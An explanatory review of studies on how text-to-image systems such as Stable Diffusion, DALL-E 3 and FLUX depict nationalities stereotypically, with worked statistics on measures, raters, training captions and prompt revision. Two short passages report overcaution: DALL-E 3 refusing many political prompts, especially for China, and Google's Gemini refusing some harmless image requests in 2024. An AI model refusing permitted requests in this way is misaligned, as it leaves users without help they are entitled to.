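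In *ViSAGe*, Jha, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2024) started with stereotypes instead of a list of objects, taking them from SeeGULL, an earlier collection of written stereotypes about nationalities. Of its 1,994 attributes, they kept the 385 that all three annotators agreed a picture can show, such as "sombrero", and dropped others, such as "talkative". They then used Stable Diffusion 1.4 to generate 15 portraits for each of 135 national groups.

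For each portrait, three annotators saw the group's stereotypical attributes mixed with an equal number of random ones. They selected every attribute they could see and drew boxes around the evidence. They did not see which group the portrait was meant to represent, so the country's name could not bias them towards selecting an attribute such as a sombrero.

The main measure is a ratio:

θ = share of stereotypical attributes selected / share of random attributes selected

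On average, annotators selected stereotypical attributes three times as often as random ones. The ratio was 27 for Nigerians and infinite for Swedes, Danes, Togolese and Zimbabweans, for whom nobody selected any random attribute.

These ratios are unstable for groups with few attributes on the list. If a group has two stereotypical attributes and two random ones, 15 portraits and three annotators give each pair 90 chances to be selected. Nine selections for the stereotypical pair and one for the random pair give a ratio of 9, but without that one random selection the ratio would be infinite. The overall ratio of three is much more reliable than the ranking of groups.

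A ratio above 1 doesn't necessarily mean that the portraits exaggerate. The stereotypes for Sudanese people include "dark", which would also apply to most accurate portraits. "Poor", which appeared in about half of the Bangladeshi portraits, is more worrying. Having annotators apply the same lists to real photographs would show how much of the ratio comes from Stable Diffusion.

Jha and colleagues report more offensive portrayals of people from Africa, South America and South East Asia. They calculated offensiveness by combining SeeGULL's ratings of the written words for attributes with how often annotators saw those attributes in the portraits, so the scores are not viewers' ratings of the portraits themselves. The highest and lowest scores don't follow the regional pattern closely. Jordanians and Albanians are among the five groups with the most offensive portrayals, and Nepalese are among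 the five with the least offensive ones.

A second test used CLIP embeddings instead of annotators. For 121 of the 135 groups, default portraits were more similar to portraits from prompts that added a stereotype than to those from prompts that added some other attribute. Chance alone would give about 68. The count doesn't show how large the differences are, though, and an odd random attribute may change a portrait of any nationality more than a stereotypical one does. In the most convincing example, Stable Diffusion's portraits of Bangladeshis looked alike whether the prompt added "poor", "rich" or neither, while either word clearly changed its portraits of Swiss people.

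### Comments from the people portrayed

Ratings show that something is wrong with a picture but seldom show what. *I don't see myself represented here at all* (Ghosh, Lutz and Caliskan, 2024) reports interviews with 14 users of Stable Diffusion, who were shown 50 portraits for each of two prompts that matched their nationality or gender. A Canadian man of Asian descent saw only "tall white guys with beards". An Egyptian woman objected to the pharaohs and pyramids, and a Chinese woman noticed people in face masks. A Venezuelan woman was too angry to talk for several minutes after learning that Stable Diffusion's filter had blacked out 8 of the 50 pictures of Venezuelan women as too explicit.

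Two interviewees had similar complaints, but population statistics support the first more strongly than the second. An Indian man from a city saw only rural people in the pictures. He thought this made some sense in a mostly rural country, but had still expected one or two pictures of people like him. About a third of Indians live in towns and cities, so 50 accurate portraits would include about 17 urban people, far more than he expected. A Bangladeshi woman from an Indigenous community found nobody from her community among 50 portraits of Bangladeshi women. If Indigenous people make up 1% of the population, an accurate generator would leave them out of a set of 50 about 60% of the time. Her complaint may well be justified, but checking it would require several hundred portraits.

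In *How AI reduces the world to stereotypes*, Turk (2023) asked experts about Rest of World's 3,000 Midjourney pictures. Doyin Atewologun said that the Nigerian portraits followed a formula of head ties, big jewellery, short caps for men, and red, yellow and orange clothes. Real dress varies much more between Nigeria's 300 or so ethnic groups; Tiv clothing, for instance, has black and white stripes. The article doesn't measure the colours, so her remark is a good hypothesis to test by comparing the clothes in the 100 portraits with those in everyday photographs.

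Very few of the Nigerian pictures showed anything like a hijab, although about half of Nigerians are Muslim. The expected number depends on how many women the pictures show:

expected hijabs = pictures × share of women × share of Muslims × share of Muslim women who wear one

If about half the women in a country were Muslim and 60% of those wore a hijab, 100 portraits with equal numbers of women and men should include about 15 hijabs. If only 20 of the portraits showed women, they should include about 6. Midjourney showed mostly men for "person" in almost every country, so the lack of hijabs may be partly due to the lack of women. The article gives no exact count of hijabs.

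AlgorithmWatch's *Some image generators produce more problematic stereotypes than others* followed up on these findings and reported that, unlike Midjourney, some other tools made serious efforts to vary the people they showed, but none succeeded. Nobody appears to have repeated the 3,000-picture analysis with 2026 generators.

Residents raised similar points in the workshops for *Back to the communities*. Nigerian participants rejected every picture of breakfast, and one said that none showed a typical Igbo breakfast. Pictures of Kampala, Uganda's capital, showed only rural scenes and poor people. Swiss participants noticed stereotypes but were more forgiving, accepting them as the idealised image that Switzerland itself promotes to tourists.

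### Whose surroundings the ratings describe

Researchers find most of their raters online, which leaves out much of the world. Basu and colleagues tried to recruit people in 88 countries and got enough responses in 27, including only one African country, South Africa. They received two responses from Nigeria, one from Pakistan and none from Ethiopia, Egypt or the Philippines. Bayramli and colleagues found their Ethiopian, Pakistani, Indonesian, Azerbaijani and South Korean raters through college communities.

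People who live in cities and have been to college may see a different country from the one most residents know. Suppose 60% of a country's people live in villages, but 90% of the raters live in cities, and everyone gives a 5 to a house like those nearby and a 1 to any other house. A village house would then average 1.4 among the raters, compared with 3.4 if the whole population rated it.

| Picture | Average from these raters | Average from the whole population |
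|---|---|---|
| Village house | 1.4 | 3.4 |
| City house | 4.6 | 2.6 |

The raters would prefer the city house by a wide margin, although more people are familiar with the village house. If a developer adjusted a generator to please these raters, its images would become less representative. Researchers who recorded where each rater lives could give the village raters more weight, provided they had recruited enough of them.

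Small groups of raters can also misrepresent a country's views. If 70% of residents would accept a picture, there is a 22% chance that at least two of three randomly chosen raters would reject it. Basu and colleagues averaged 20 raters per country, but their margins of error were mostly 0.3 to 0.5 points, too wide to rank countries in the middle of the list.

More raters would reduce this error but would not remove real disagreement. On average, 81% of Basu and colleagues' participants chose the most common rating for flags, compared with 41% for kitchens. If 20 people chose among five options at random, the most popular option would typically get about 32%, rather than the 20% the paper treats as chance, so agreement about kitchens was only modestly better than chance. People in one country have many kinds of kitchens, so it would help to publish the full distribution of ratings as well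 as the average.

Some residents also miss errors about other parts of their own country. In the workshops, French-speaking Swiss participants did not notice a mixture of central Swiss and German culture, which the researchers attributed to the participants' unfamiliarity with both.

Even an ideal panel could give different answers depending on the question. *Where Culture Fades* (2025) asked participants to guess which culture a picture came from and, in a separate task, to select the pictures that represented a culture they had been told. A sombrero helps people guess that a picture is meant to show Mexico, but it doesn't necessarily make the picture representative of Mexico. DALLE Street's annotators usually failed to guess the country but still accepted nearly all of the pictures as typical.

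"Representative" can mean that a picture shows something found in the country, or that a set of pictures shows things about as often as they occur there. Raters who see one picture at a time can say whether a house like the one shown exists nearby, but not whether the generator draws it too often. If every picture of Finland showed the same red cottage, each could still get a rating of 4. The interviewees saw 50 portraits at once, so they could notice who was missing. Researchers could combine the two methods by showing residents a large set of pictures and asking how many should look different.

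Residents may also want something other than an accurate picture, as the Swiss participants did. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) names preference as the standard in its title. Measuring what a community prefers is reasonable, but preferences can't replace a census figure or a photograph as evidence of what the country looks like.

### Viewers' beliefs after seeing generated faces

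Most of the evidence on whether stereotyped pictures change what viewers believe concerns race and gender in the United States. *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki, 2024) reports four preregistered survey experiments. The participants, all US residents, looked at six generated faces, described each one, and then estimated a percentage.

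| Percentage to estimate | Stereotyped set | Varied set |
|---|---|---|
| White people among US chefs, dietitians or journalists | Six white people | One person from each of six racial groups |
| Men among US accountants, tailors or mathematicians | Six men | Three men and three women |
| Middle Eastern men with beards | Six men with beards | Men with varying facial hair |
| Middle Eastern women who cover their heads | Six women with covered heads | Three with covered heads, three without |

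People who saw the varied set gave lower estimates on all four questions than people who saw no pictures. The stereotyped set raised estimates on every question except the one about white people. Telling participants that the faces came from AI or from an artist made no significant difference.

The size of these effects is unclear because the paper reports significance levels but no effect sizes. The researchers planned their sample to detect a difference of half a standard deviation between groups (a Cohen's d of 0.5), which would be 10 percentage points if people's estimates had a standard deviation of 20 points. The actual effects could be smaller or larger, and anyone could calculate them from the public data.

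AlDahoul and colleagues treat a lower estimate as less biased without comparing it with the real percentage. The varied set for the first question was 17% white, far below the white share of any of the three jobs, so some viewers' estimates may have become less accurate. The participants had also just described the race, gender, beard or head covering of six people, so they could easily have guessed what the researchers were studying. Because they answered immediately, the experiments can't show whether the effect lasts a week.

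In one experiment from *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, one group saw Stable Diffusion's pictures of financial managers, 85% of which showed white men, and a comparison group saw abstract patterns. Participants judged photographs of white, Asian and Black men and women. *Stereotypes in artificial intelligence-generated content* reports five experiments, with 2,994 US adults, on which pictures people choose. People made fewer biased choices when fewer of the available pictures were stereotyped, but knowing about stereotypes didn't stop them from choosing stereotyped pictures that seemed harmless.

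None of these experiments measured beliefs about a country. The questions about Middle Eastern beards and head coverings come closest, but they combine many countries with different customs. To test this directly, researchers could show one group images of six Mexicans in sombreros and another group images of six Mexicans in varied clothes, then ask both groups how many Mexicans wear sombreros on an ordinary day. Including participants who have lived in Mexico would show whether personal experience makes people harder to influence.

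## Which part of the system produces the associations

When a researcher asked DALL-E 3 for "an opposition politician in Australia", the revised prompt described the Sydney Opera House in the background and a koala in a eucalyptus tree. The koala was in the text before the image model generated anything. But Stable Diffusion 3 has no built-in step for revising prompts, and it still showed 69% of Iranians in turbans. Country associations can evidently enter a system at more than one point, and correcting them at one point may not correct them at the others.

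### How often captions mention each country

An image model learns what a country's name means from captions that mention the country. In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) traced captions to countries in three English-language collections, Re-LAION (a cleaned version of the LAION data behind the early Stable Diffusion models), DataComp and CC12M. For each of 20 common objects, such as houses, kitchens, roads and flags, they took up to a million captions from each collection. Gemini 2.5 Flash picked out place names and matched them to countries using a geographic database. A separate classifier removed images that didn't show the object. On 5,000 captions the researchers labelled by hand, the country matching had 91% precision and 93% recall.

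Of the captions that name a place, 48.0% refer to the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada. African countries account for 3.8% and South American countries for 1.8%. In Re-LAION, 47.5% of countries have less than two thirds of the house captions expected from their number of households.

In Re-LAION, 55.1% of captions name no place. The share ranges from 12.8% for islands to 87.9% for toilets, and is 83.0% for kitchens. This fits the suggestion by Mukherjee and colleagues that people rarely mention the country when they photograph ordinary life at home. A model therefore has few examples of what a kitchen in a particular country looks like. The researchers' sample contained 30,818 kitchen images from the United States and 144 from Morocco.

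The number of captions per country in Re-LAION had a correlation of 0.84 with GDP, but only 0.26 with population and 0.34 with the number of internet users. The low correlation with internet users weakens the explanation in *OASIS Uncovers* that nationalities with fewer internet users appear less in the training data. The correlation with GDP may depend heavily on the United States, which ranks first on both measures. For houses, where 60.8% of the captions refer to Europe and only 22.0% to North America, the correlation with GDP was only 0.28.

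South America accounts for 1.6% of Re-LAION's English captions but 26.4% of its Spanish ones. Much of the material missing from English collections is therefore already on the web, and a developer could add it without commissioning new photographs.

Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, used a simpler count on another collection, searching the captions for country names and the matching adjectives. China came first with 1.78 million images, followed by France, the United States and India. This method misses captions that mention only places such as Ohio or London, and it counts "French doors" as a mention of France, which helps explain why the United States isn't first.

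They also used software to detect people, and it found them in 24% of the images for China, compared with 36% for the United States and 38% for India. The researchers have released the positions of all the people they detected. Someone could use these to count the people per image for each country and directly test whether training photographs of African countries are more crowded than those of European ones, at least for models trained on LAION.

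### What the captions and images show

Numbers alone don't determine what a model learns about a country. Basu and colleagues measured the variety of each country's images with the Vendi score, which estimates how many effectively different images a set contains:

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

The λᵢ are the eigenvalues of a table of similarities between the images, divided by the number of images. Two images score 2 if they have nothing in common, 1 if they are identical, and about 1.4 if their similarity is 0.8.

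Norway has more road images than Mexico in Re-LAION, but they are less varied, with a score of 8.82 compared with 13.98. The Norwegian captions mostly describe mountains, views and bridges, while the Mexican ones mention police, the state and migrants. Even if every photograph is genuine, a model trained on them could learn to associate Norwegian roads with scenery and Mexican roads with trouble. The evidence for this difference in captions is a pair of word clouds, so the size of the difference is unknown.

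Girrbach and colleagues used a classifier to label the apparent ethnicity of people in the images. People labelled Middle Eastern appeared with crime-related caption words about three times as often as expected from their share of the collection. People labelled Black appeared with these words 51% more often than expected, and people labelled white 22% less often. Descriptions of Middle Eastern men were also strongly linked to weapons and the military, while those of Southeast Asian women were linked to markets, fruit and vegetables.

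The method partly creates the link between themes and ethnicity, because the researchers trained the classifier on images whose captions contained words related to particular countries. The themes also came from descriptions written by a vision-language model, whereas the results for crime words came from the original captions.

To test how such patterns pass into models, the researchers compared the balance of women and men in the training images with the balance in Stable Diffusion's pictures, across more than 2,000 words for social roles, such as "sailor". The correlation was 0.80, so a linear fit accounts for about 64% of the variation between words.

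The 64% is the share of the variation that a straight line explains, which can differ from the share of the bias that the data caused. If a model doubled every imbalance in its data, a straight line would explain 100% of the variation, even though half of the final imbalance would come from the model. Girrbach and colleagues suspect that Stable Diffusion pushes moderate imbalances towards the extremes. Their test for ethnicity was inconclusive because too few of the words appeared with people who weren't white. Nobody seems to have made an equivalent measurement for countries.

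### Variety lost between the data and the pictures

Basu and colleagues could compare Stable Diffusion 1.3's pictures directly with its training images, because the model was trained only on LAION images with English captions. They generated 250 pictures for each combination of object and country, with prompts such as "photo of a car in India". On average, the training images were 2.7 times as varied as the generated ones. Most of the generated pictures looked reasonably realistic, but they covered almost none of the range in the training images.

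Indian cars are the clearest example. The training images show many kinds of car, while the generated cars tend to be old and dilapidated. If this holds beyond the examples in the paper, the model would have learned from a varied set and reproduced only a small part of it, so the stereotype can't simply be a copy of the data.

But the comparison favours the training images because their captions differ, and some name a city, a make of car or a car hire firm, whereas the researchers repeated one prompt 250 times. They reduced this problem by using only training captions of up to ten words or pieces of words. A fairer test would use those captions as the prompts. If the generated cars were then as varied as the real ones, the short prompt would explain most of the loss of variety.

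### Tracking attributes through the generation steps

*OASIS Uncovers* looked inside the image models for the point at which a stereotype appears. At each step, the network predicts a direction in which to change the unfinished picture. The researchers recorded this direction, v, for a prompt such as "A photo of an Iranian person". For the same unfinished picture, they also calculated the directions for a description of an old person, v⁺, and a young person, v⁻. The difference between those two is the direction that makes the person look older. The Stereotype Propagation Index (SPI) measures how closely the actual step follows it:

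SPI = cos(v, v⁺ − v⁻)

Suppose a picture consisted of only two numbers, with v = (3, 1), v⁺ = (4, 2) and v⁻ = (2, 4). The direction towards old age would be (2, −2), and SPI would be 4/(√10 × √8), or about 0.45. SPI is positive when the step makes the person look older and negative when it makes them look younger.

In one picture of an Iranian person, age and a beard appeared within the first three steps, and gender at step 7. These attributes hardly changed after step 20, and the same was true in pictures of Indians.

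The timing is useful for correcting stereotypes, since a correction that starts halfway through generation would come too late. It is weaker evidence about where stereotypes come from, because models of this kind generally form large shapes early and fine details late. A beard would probably appear just as early in a picture of a Norwegian fisherman. Repeating the measurement for other nationalities and for "a photo of a person" would show whether anything about the timing is specific to Iranians.

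The researchers also extended the direction of the first step to the end, as if every later step had followed it. For three pictures of Iranians, this produced a person with a turban and a beard, even where the finished picture had neither. At the first step the image is only noise, so the prediction is close to an average of the pictures the model might make for the prompt. An average of pictures in which 69% of people wear turbans would show a turban. The first-step pictures therefore largely repeat the information in the shares for the finished images, although they also show that later steps can move away from the stereotype.

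### Searching for prompts that give the same pictures

*OASIS Uncovers* also searched for other words that lead to the pictures generated for a nationality. The researchers grouped FLUX.1's pictures by their CLIP embeddings and picked out groups whose pictures shared a visible stereotype. A language model then extended the phrase "This is a photo of" in many ways, and the search kept the versions that CLIP scored as closest to the group.

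The results included "Imam" and "Sheikh" for a group of Iranian pictures, "brero" (a fragment of "sombrero") for Mexican ones, and "Democrat" for American ones. When the researchers gave some of these phrases to FLUX.1, it produced pictures much like the originals, including blurred US flags behind the Americans.

This shows that FLUX.1 depicts "an Iranian person" and "an imam" in similar ways, at least for the chosen group. It doesn't show that the word "Iranian" works by activating the idea of an imam. The search relied on CLIP until the final check, and the researchers had selected by eye a group of pictures showing bearded men in turbans, so religious titles were a likely result. Searching for phrases that match all 2,000 pictures of Iranians would be a stricter test.

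### WORLDVIEW's test of revised prompts

Users of the web versions of commercial systems usually can't see the revised prompts. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* studied the revision step with a benchmark called WORLDVIEW. It starts with 280 everyday prompts in English, such as "a living room", from 14 areas of life including housing, work, politics and religion. The researchers translated these into 14 more languages and added a place, such as "in Italy" in Italian. The original 280 prompts and their versions for 31 pairings of language and place make a total of 8,960 prompts in 15 languages.

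They submitted the prompts to DALL-E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT-Image-1.5 and collected the revised versions. xAI's system was also on their list, but xAI stopped returning revised prompts around March 2026. DALL-E 3 refused many prompts about politics. It refused 72% of those for China, but less than 17% of those for each English-speaking context.

The *markedness score* measures how much naming a place changes the revised prompt. It is the cosine distance between the embeddings of the revised prompts with and without a place, averaged over all 280 prompts.

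The *flattening score* measures whether the same few words keep turning up. It starts with the words that the language model added and uses tf-idf to find those distinctive of each context. The score is the average of two shares:

- prevalence, the share of the different added words that are distinctive (above the 75th percentile of the system's tf-idf scores)
- spread, the share of prompts that contain at least one of the context's ten most distinctive words

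Here is a small invented example with four prompts for Finland, in which only "snow" and "birch" are distinctive.

| Prompt | Similarity to the version without a place | Distinctive words added |
|---|---|---|
| A lawyer | 0.7 | snow |
| A wedding | 0.6 | birch |
| A bus | 0.8 | none |
| A kitchen | 0.5 | snow, birch |

The distances are 0.3, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.5, so the markedness score is 0.35. If the language model added ten different words in total, prevalence is 2/10, or 0.2. Spread is 3/4, or 0.75, and the flattening score is 0.475.

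### Results for the 31 contexts

The United States had the lowest markedness score in all three systems (0.21 to 0.31), followed by the United Kingdom (0.24 to 0.35). Finland, with prompts in Finnish, had the highest score, up to 0.47, and contexts in the Middle East and North Africa scored almost as high.

Chance variation between revisions probably accounts for part of every score. Running the revision twice on the prompts that name no place, then comparing the two versions, would show how large this part is. Translation may also add to the distances, because GPT-Image returned about half of its revised prompts in languages other than English and the researchers had to translate them back before the comparison. The order of the contexts is therefore more informative than the exact scores.

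Switzerland and the Nordic countries had most of the highest flattening scores. For these countries, at least one of the ten most distinctive words, such as "snow", "alpine" or "chalet", appeared in 77% to 96% of the revised prompts, including those about advertising and politics. The United States, Germany and Romania had the lowest average scores. Flattening therefore affects Western countries too, although the words for some non-Western countries are just as recognisable. Egypt's include "pyramid" and "sphinx", and Saudi Arabia's include "desert" and "thobe", a long robe. "Sombrero" is among Mexico's top ten words for DALL-E 3 and Imagen 4, but not for GPT-Image.

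The high scores for Switzerland depend on how the researchers combined the two shares. They write that they chose the ordinary average over the geometric mean to penalise contexts with one high share and one low one, but the geometric mean penalises such contexts more. A context with a prevalence of 0.2 and a spread of 0.9 has an ordinary average of 0.55 and a geometric mean of 0.42. A context with 0.5 for both shares would rank below it on the ordinary average and above it on the geometric mean.

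The words behind a high flattening score can still be accurate. Snow is common in Finland for much of the year, but the revised prompts mention it too often. Comparing its frequency in the prompts with the share of snowy days, or of photographs with snow, would show how much they exaggerate.

### Original and revised prompts compared

Stereotyped words in a revised prompt matter less if the image model would produce the same things without them. To test this, the researchers ran English prompts for Australia, India, the United Kingdom and the United States, along with GPT-Image's revised versions, through two image models that have no revision step, SDXL Lightning and FLUX.2. A vision-language model described every picture. Each image model and its settings stayed the same, so differences between the two sets of pictures come from the change in the prompt, apart from random variation.

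The table shows how often some words appeared in the descriptions, based on about 270 pairs of pictures per country. All the increases were statistically significant.

| Country and word | FLUX.2, original | FLUX.2, revised | SDXL, original | SDXL, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia: desert | 0.0% | 14.3% | 1.5% | 9.6% |
| Australia: arid | 2.6% | 13.6% | 2.2% | 11.4% |
| UK: Union (as in Union Jack) | 11.7% | 40.1% | 2.2% | 18.2% |
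| UK: decker (as in double-decker) | 5.5% | 16.1% | 1.1% | 12.8% |

These results come from McNemar's test, which uses only pairs in which one picture has the feature and the other doesn't. For the UK, FLUX.2's pictures showed rain for none of the original prompts and 8.8% of the revised ones, which gives about 24 such pairs. If revision made no difference, rain would be equally likely to appear in either picture of each pair, and the chance of all 24 pairs differing in the same direction would be less than one in a million.

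India is a partial exception. FLUX.2 produced bindis, dhotis and curry from the original prompts, so those associations don't need a revision step. Revision added others, such as marigolds and the Taj Mahal. It also removed unpaved ground, which appeared in SDXL's Indian pictures for 6.7% of the original prompts but none of the revised ones. Revision can therefore replace signs of poverty with tourist attractions, which changes the stereotype without making the pictures more representative.

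The researchers also measured the distance between these descriptions and descriptions of pictures without a named place. For FLUX.2, revision raised the median distance from 0.59 to 0.70 for the UK and from 0.69 to 0.74 for India. SDXL's increases were smaller, and the one for India wasn't significant. These distances are weaker evidence than the words. FLUX.2's typical increase was largest for the United States (0.084), which had the least marked prompts, so some of the effect may come from the extra detail in longer prompts rather than stereotypes.

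Average flattening scores also rose, from 0.75 to 0.86 for SDXL and from 0.85 to 0.98 for FLUX.2. Some individual scores exceed 1, which is impossible for an average of two shares. The researchers apparently added the two shares here without dividing by two, so these scores aren't comparable with those for the 31 contexts.

The main experiment establishes a causal effect for four English-speaking contexts and one language model, GPT-5.4 nano. It did not include Egypt, Mexico or Saudi Arabia, whose revised prompts contain some of the most familiar stereotypes. A smaller test for Switzerland compared prompts in German, French and Italian with English prompts and revised English prompts. Revision introduced lederhosen and fondue, while changing the language mostly affected words with no cultural meaning. This suggests that the effect isn't limited to English-speaking countries, although the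 revised prompts were still in English.

The size of the effect in the original commercial systems is also uncertain. Between 33% and 46% of the most distinctive words in descriptions of their pictures were also among the most distinctive in the revised prompts. Some of the features these shared words describe would have appeared without revision, as the Indian pictures show. The remaining words could come from the image model, from less prominent words in the revised prompts or from the vision-language model that described the pictures.

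### More varied prompts and less varied pictures

Liu and colleagues compared revised prompts for pictures of Vienna with the pictures made from them, and found that the prompts named a more varied set of landmarks than the pictures showed. This does not necessarily contradict WORLDVIEW's finding that revision narrows the way a system depicts a country, because WORLDVIEW's experiment compared pictures made with and without revision.

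Both results can be true at once. Suppose that pictures made without revision effectively show four different landmarks, revised prompts name three, and pictures made from those prompts show two. The revised prompts are more varied than the pictures made from them, but revision has halved the variety of the pictures.

The studies also define variety differently. Liu and colleagues compared the main landmarks across repeats of one request. WORLDVIEW's flattening score is based on words that recur across 280 different requests. A language model that added a landmark to every prompt about Austria, but chose a different one each time, could do well on the first measure and badly on the second.

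Revision may even have increased variety in the Vienna data. GPT Image 1 had the least varied landmarks when it worked directly from the user's prompt, and the pictures were more varied when GPT-4o revised the prompt first. But GPT-4o's system may have used either GPT Image 1 or its smaller version, GPT Image 1 Mini, which was more varied on its own, so the difference could come from the image model. Giving original and revised prompts for Vienna to the same image model would show whether revision makes the landmarks more varied.

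### More specific prompts

Users can try to correct a picture by describing what they want. In *GeoDiv*, naming a level of affluence in the prompt greatly widened the range of Indian scenes. Such descriptions work less well when the association is strong. Adding "rich" hardly changed the portraits of Bangladeshis, and asking for caps didn't remove the feathered headgear of Indigenous Americans.

Adding detail to a prompt can also make the images more stereotyped. In *OASIS Uncovers*, naming India or Iran undid Stable Diffusion 3's improved gender balance among doctors. The researchers suspect that the developers had balanced the training data for doctors in general. They argue that nobody could collect balanced data for every combination of job and nationality. Specific prompts avoid the need for such data, but they rely on users to notice the stereotype and correct it themselves.

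### Instructions to show a range of people

Developers can also use the revision step to add variety. DALL-E 3 turned the prompt "a family" into a picnic with an East Asian mother, a white father, and Black, South Asian and Middle Eastern children. This moves the default image away from white families, but putting all the variety in one picture produces a very unusual family. Choosing a different ethnicity for each family would vary the results across users and avoid this.

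A system can apply variety too widely. In February 2024, users shared pictures from Google's Gemini that showed Nazi-era German soldiers and America's founding fathers as people of various ethnicities. Google paused Gemini's generation of all images of people. It said it had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but hadn't allowed for prompts where a range was clearly wrong. Gemini had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests. Google began to restore the feature in August 2024 with a newer image model.

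The tuning addressed a real problem, since many generators show mostly white people when the prompt doesn't specify ethnicity. But "a German soldier in 1943" implies ethnicity without mentioning it. An instruction to vary people's ethnicity needs exceptions for such prompts, including many that name a country. A range of ethnicities that suits "a doctor" would misrepresent "a doctor in Japan", although a range of ages would suit both.

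### Guidance during generation and edits afterwards

A developer can also steer the image model without changing the prompt. Basu and colleagues cite work by Askari Hemmat and colleagues, who used the Vendi score to make a model's pictures of different countries more varied. At each step, this method pushes the unfinished picture away from pictures the model has already made. It can act early, when attributes such as beards take shape, and it doesn't require new training.

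However, aiming only for variety is risky. Stable Diffusion 1.3's generated kitchens had a Vendi score of 2.52 for Morocco and 1.67 for the United States, partly because some of the Moroccan pictures showed no kitchen. Askari Hemmat and colleagues used a set of real photographs to limit how far the pictures could vary. The results then depend on which photographs are chosen, and the extra calculations make each picture slower to produce.

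CultureAdapt, a method by Mukherjee and colleagues, edits finished pictures. It uses their inventory of objects to adapt a scene from one country to another, for example by replacing a dish or a garment. Its edits met the study's success test in 54% of cases, compared with 50% for an earlier method. If the two sets of edits were independent, each would need about 1,200 pictures before a gap of 4 percentage points could be clearly distinguished from chance.

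Even a successful edit may not make the picture more accurate, because the inventory records what DALL-E 3 associates with each country. For example, CultureAdapt could turn a French kitchen into a Mexican one by replacing the baguette with a sombrero.
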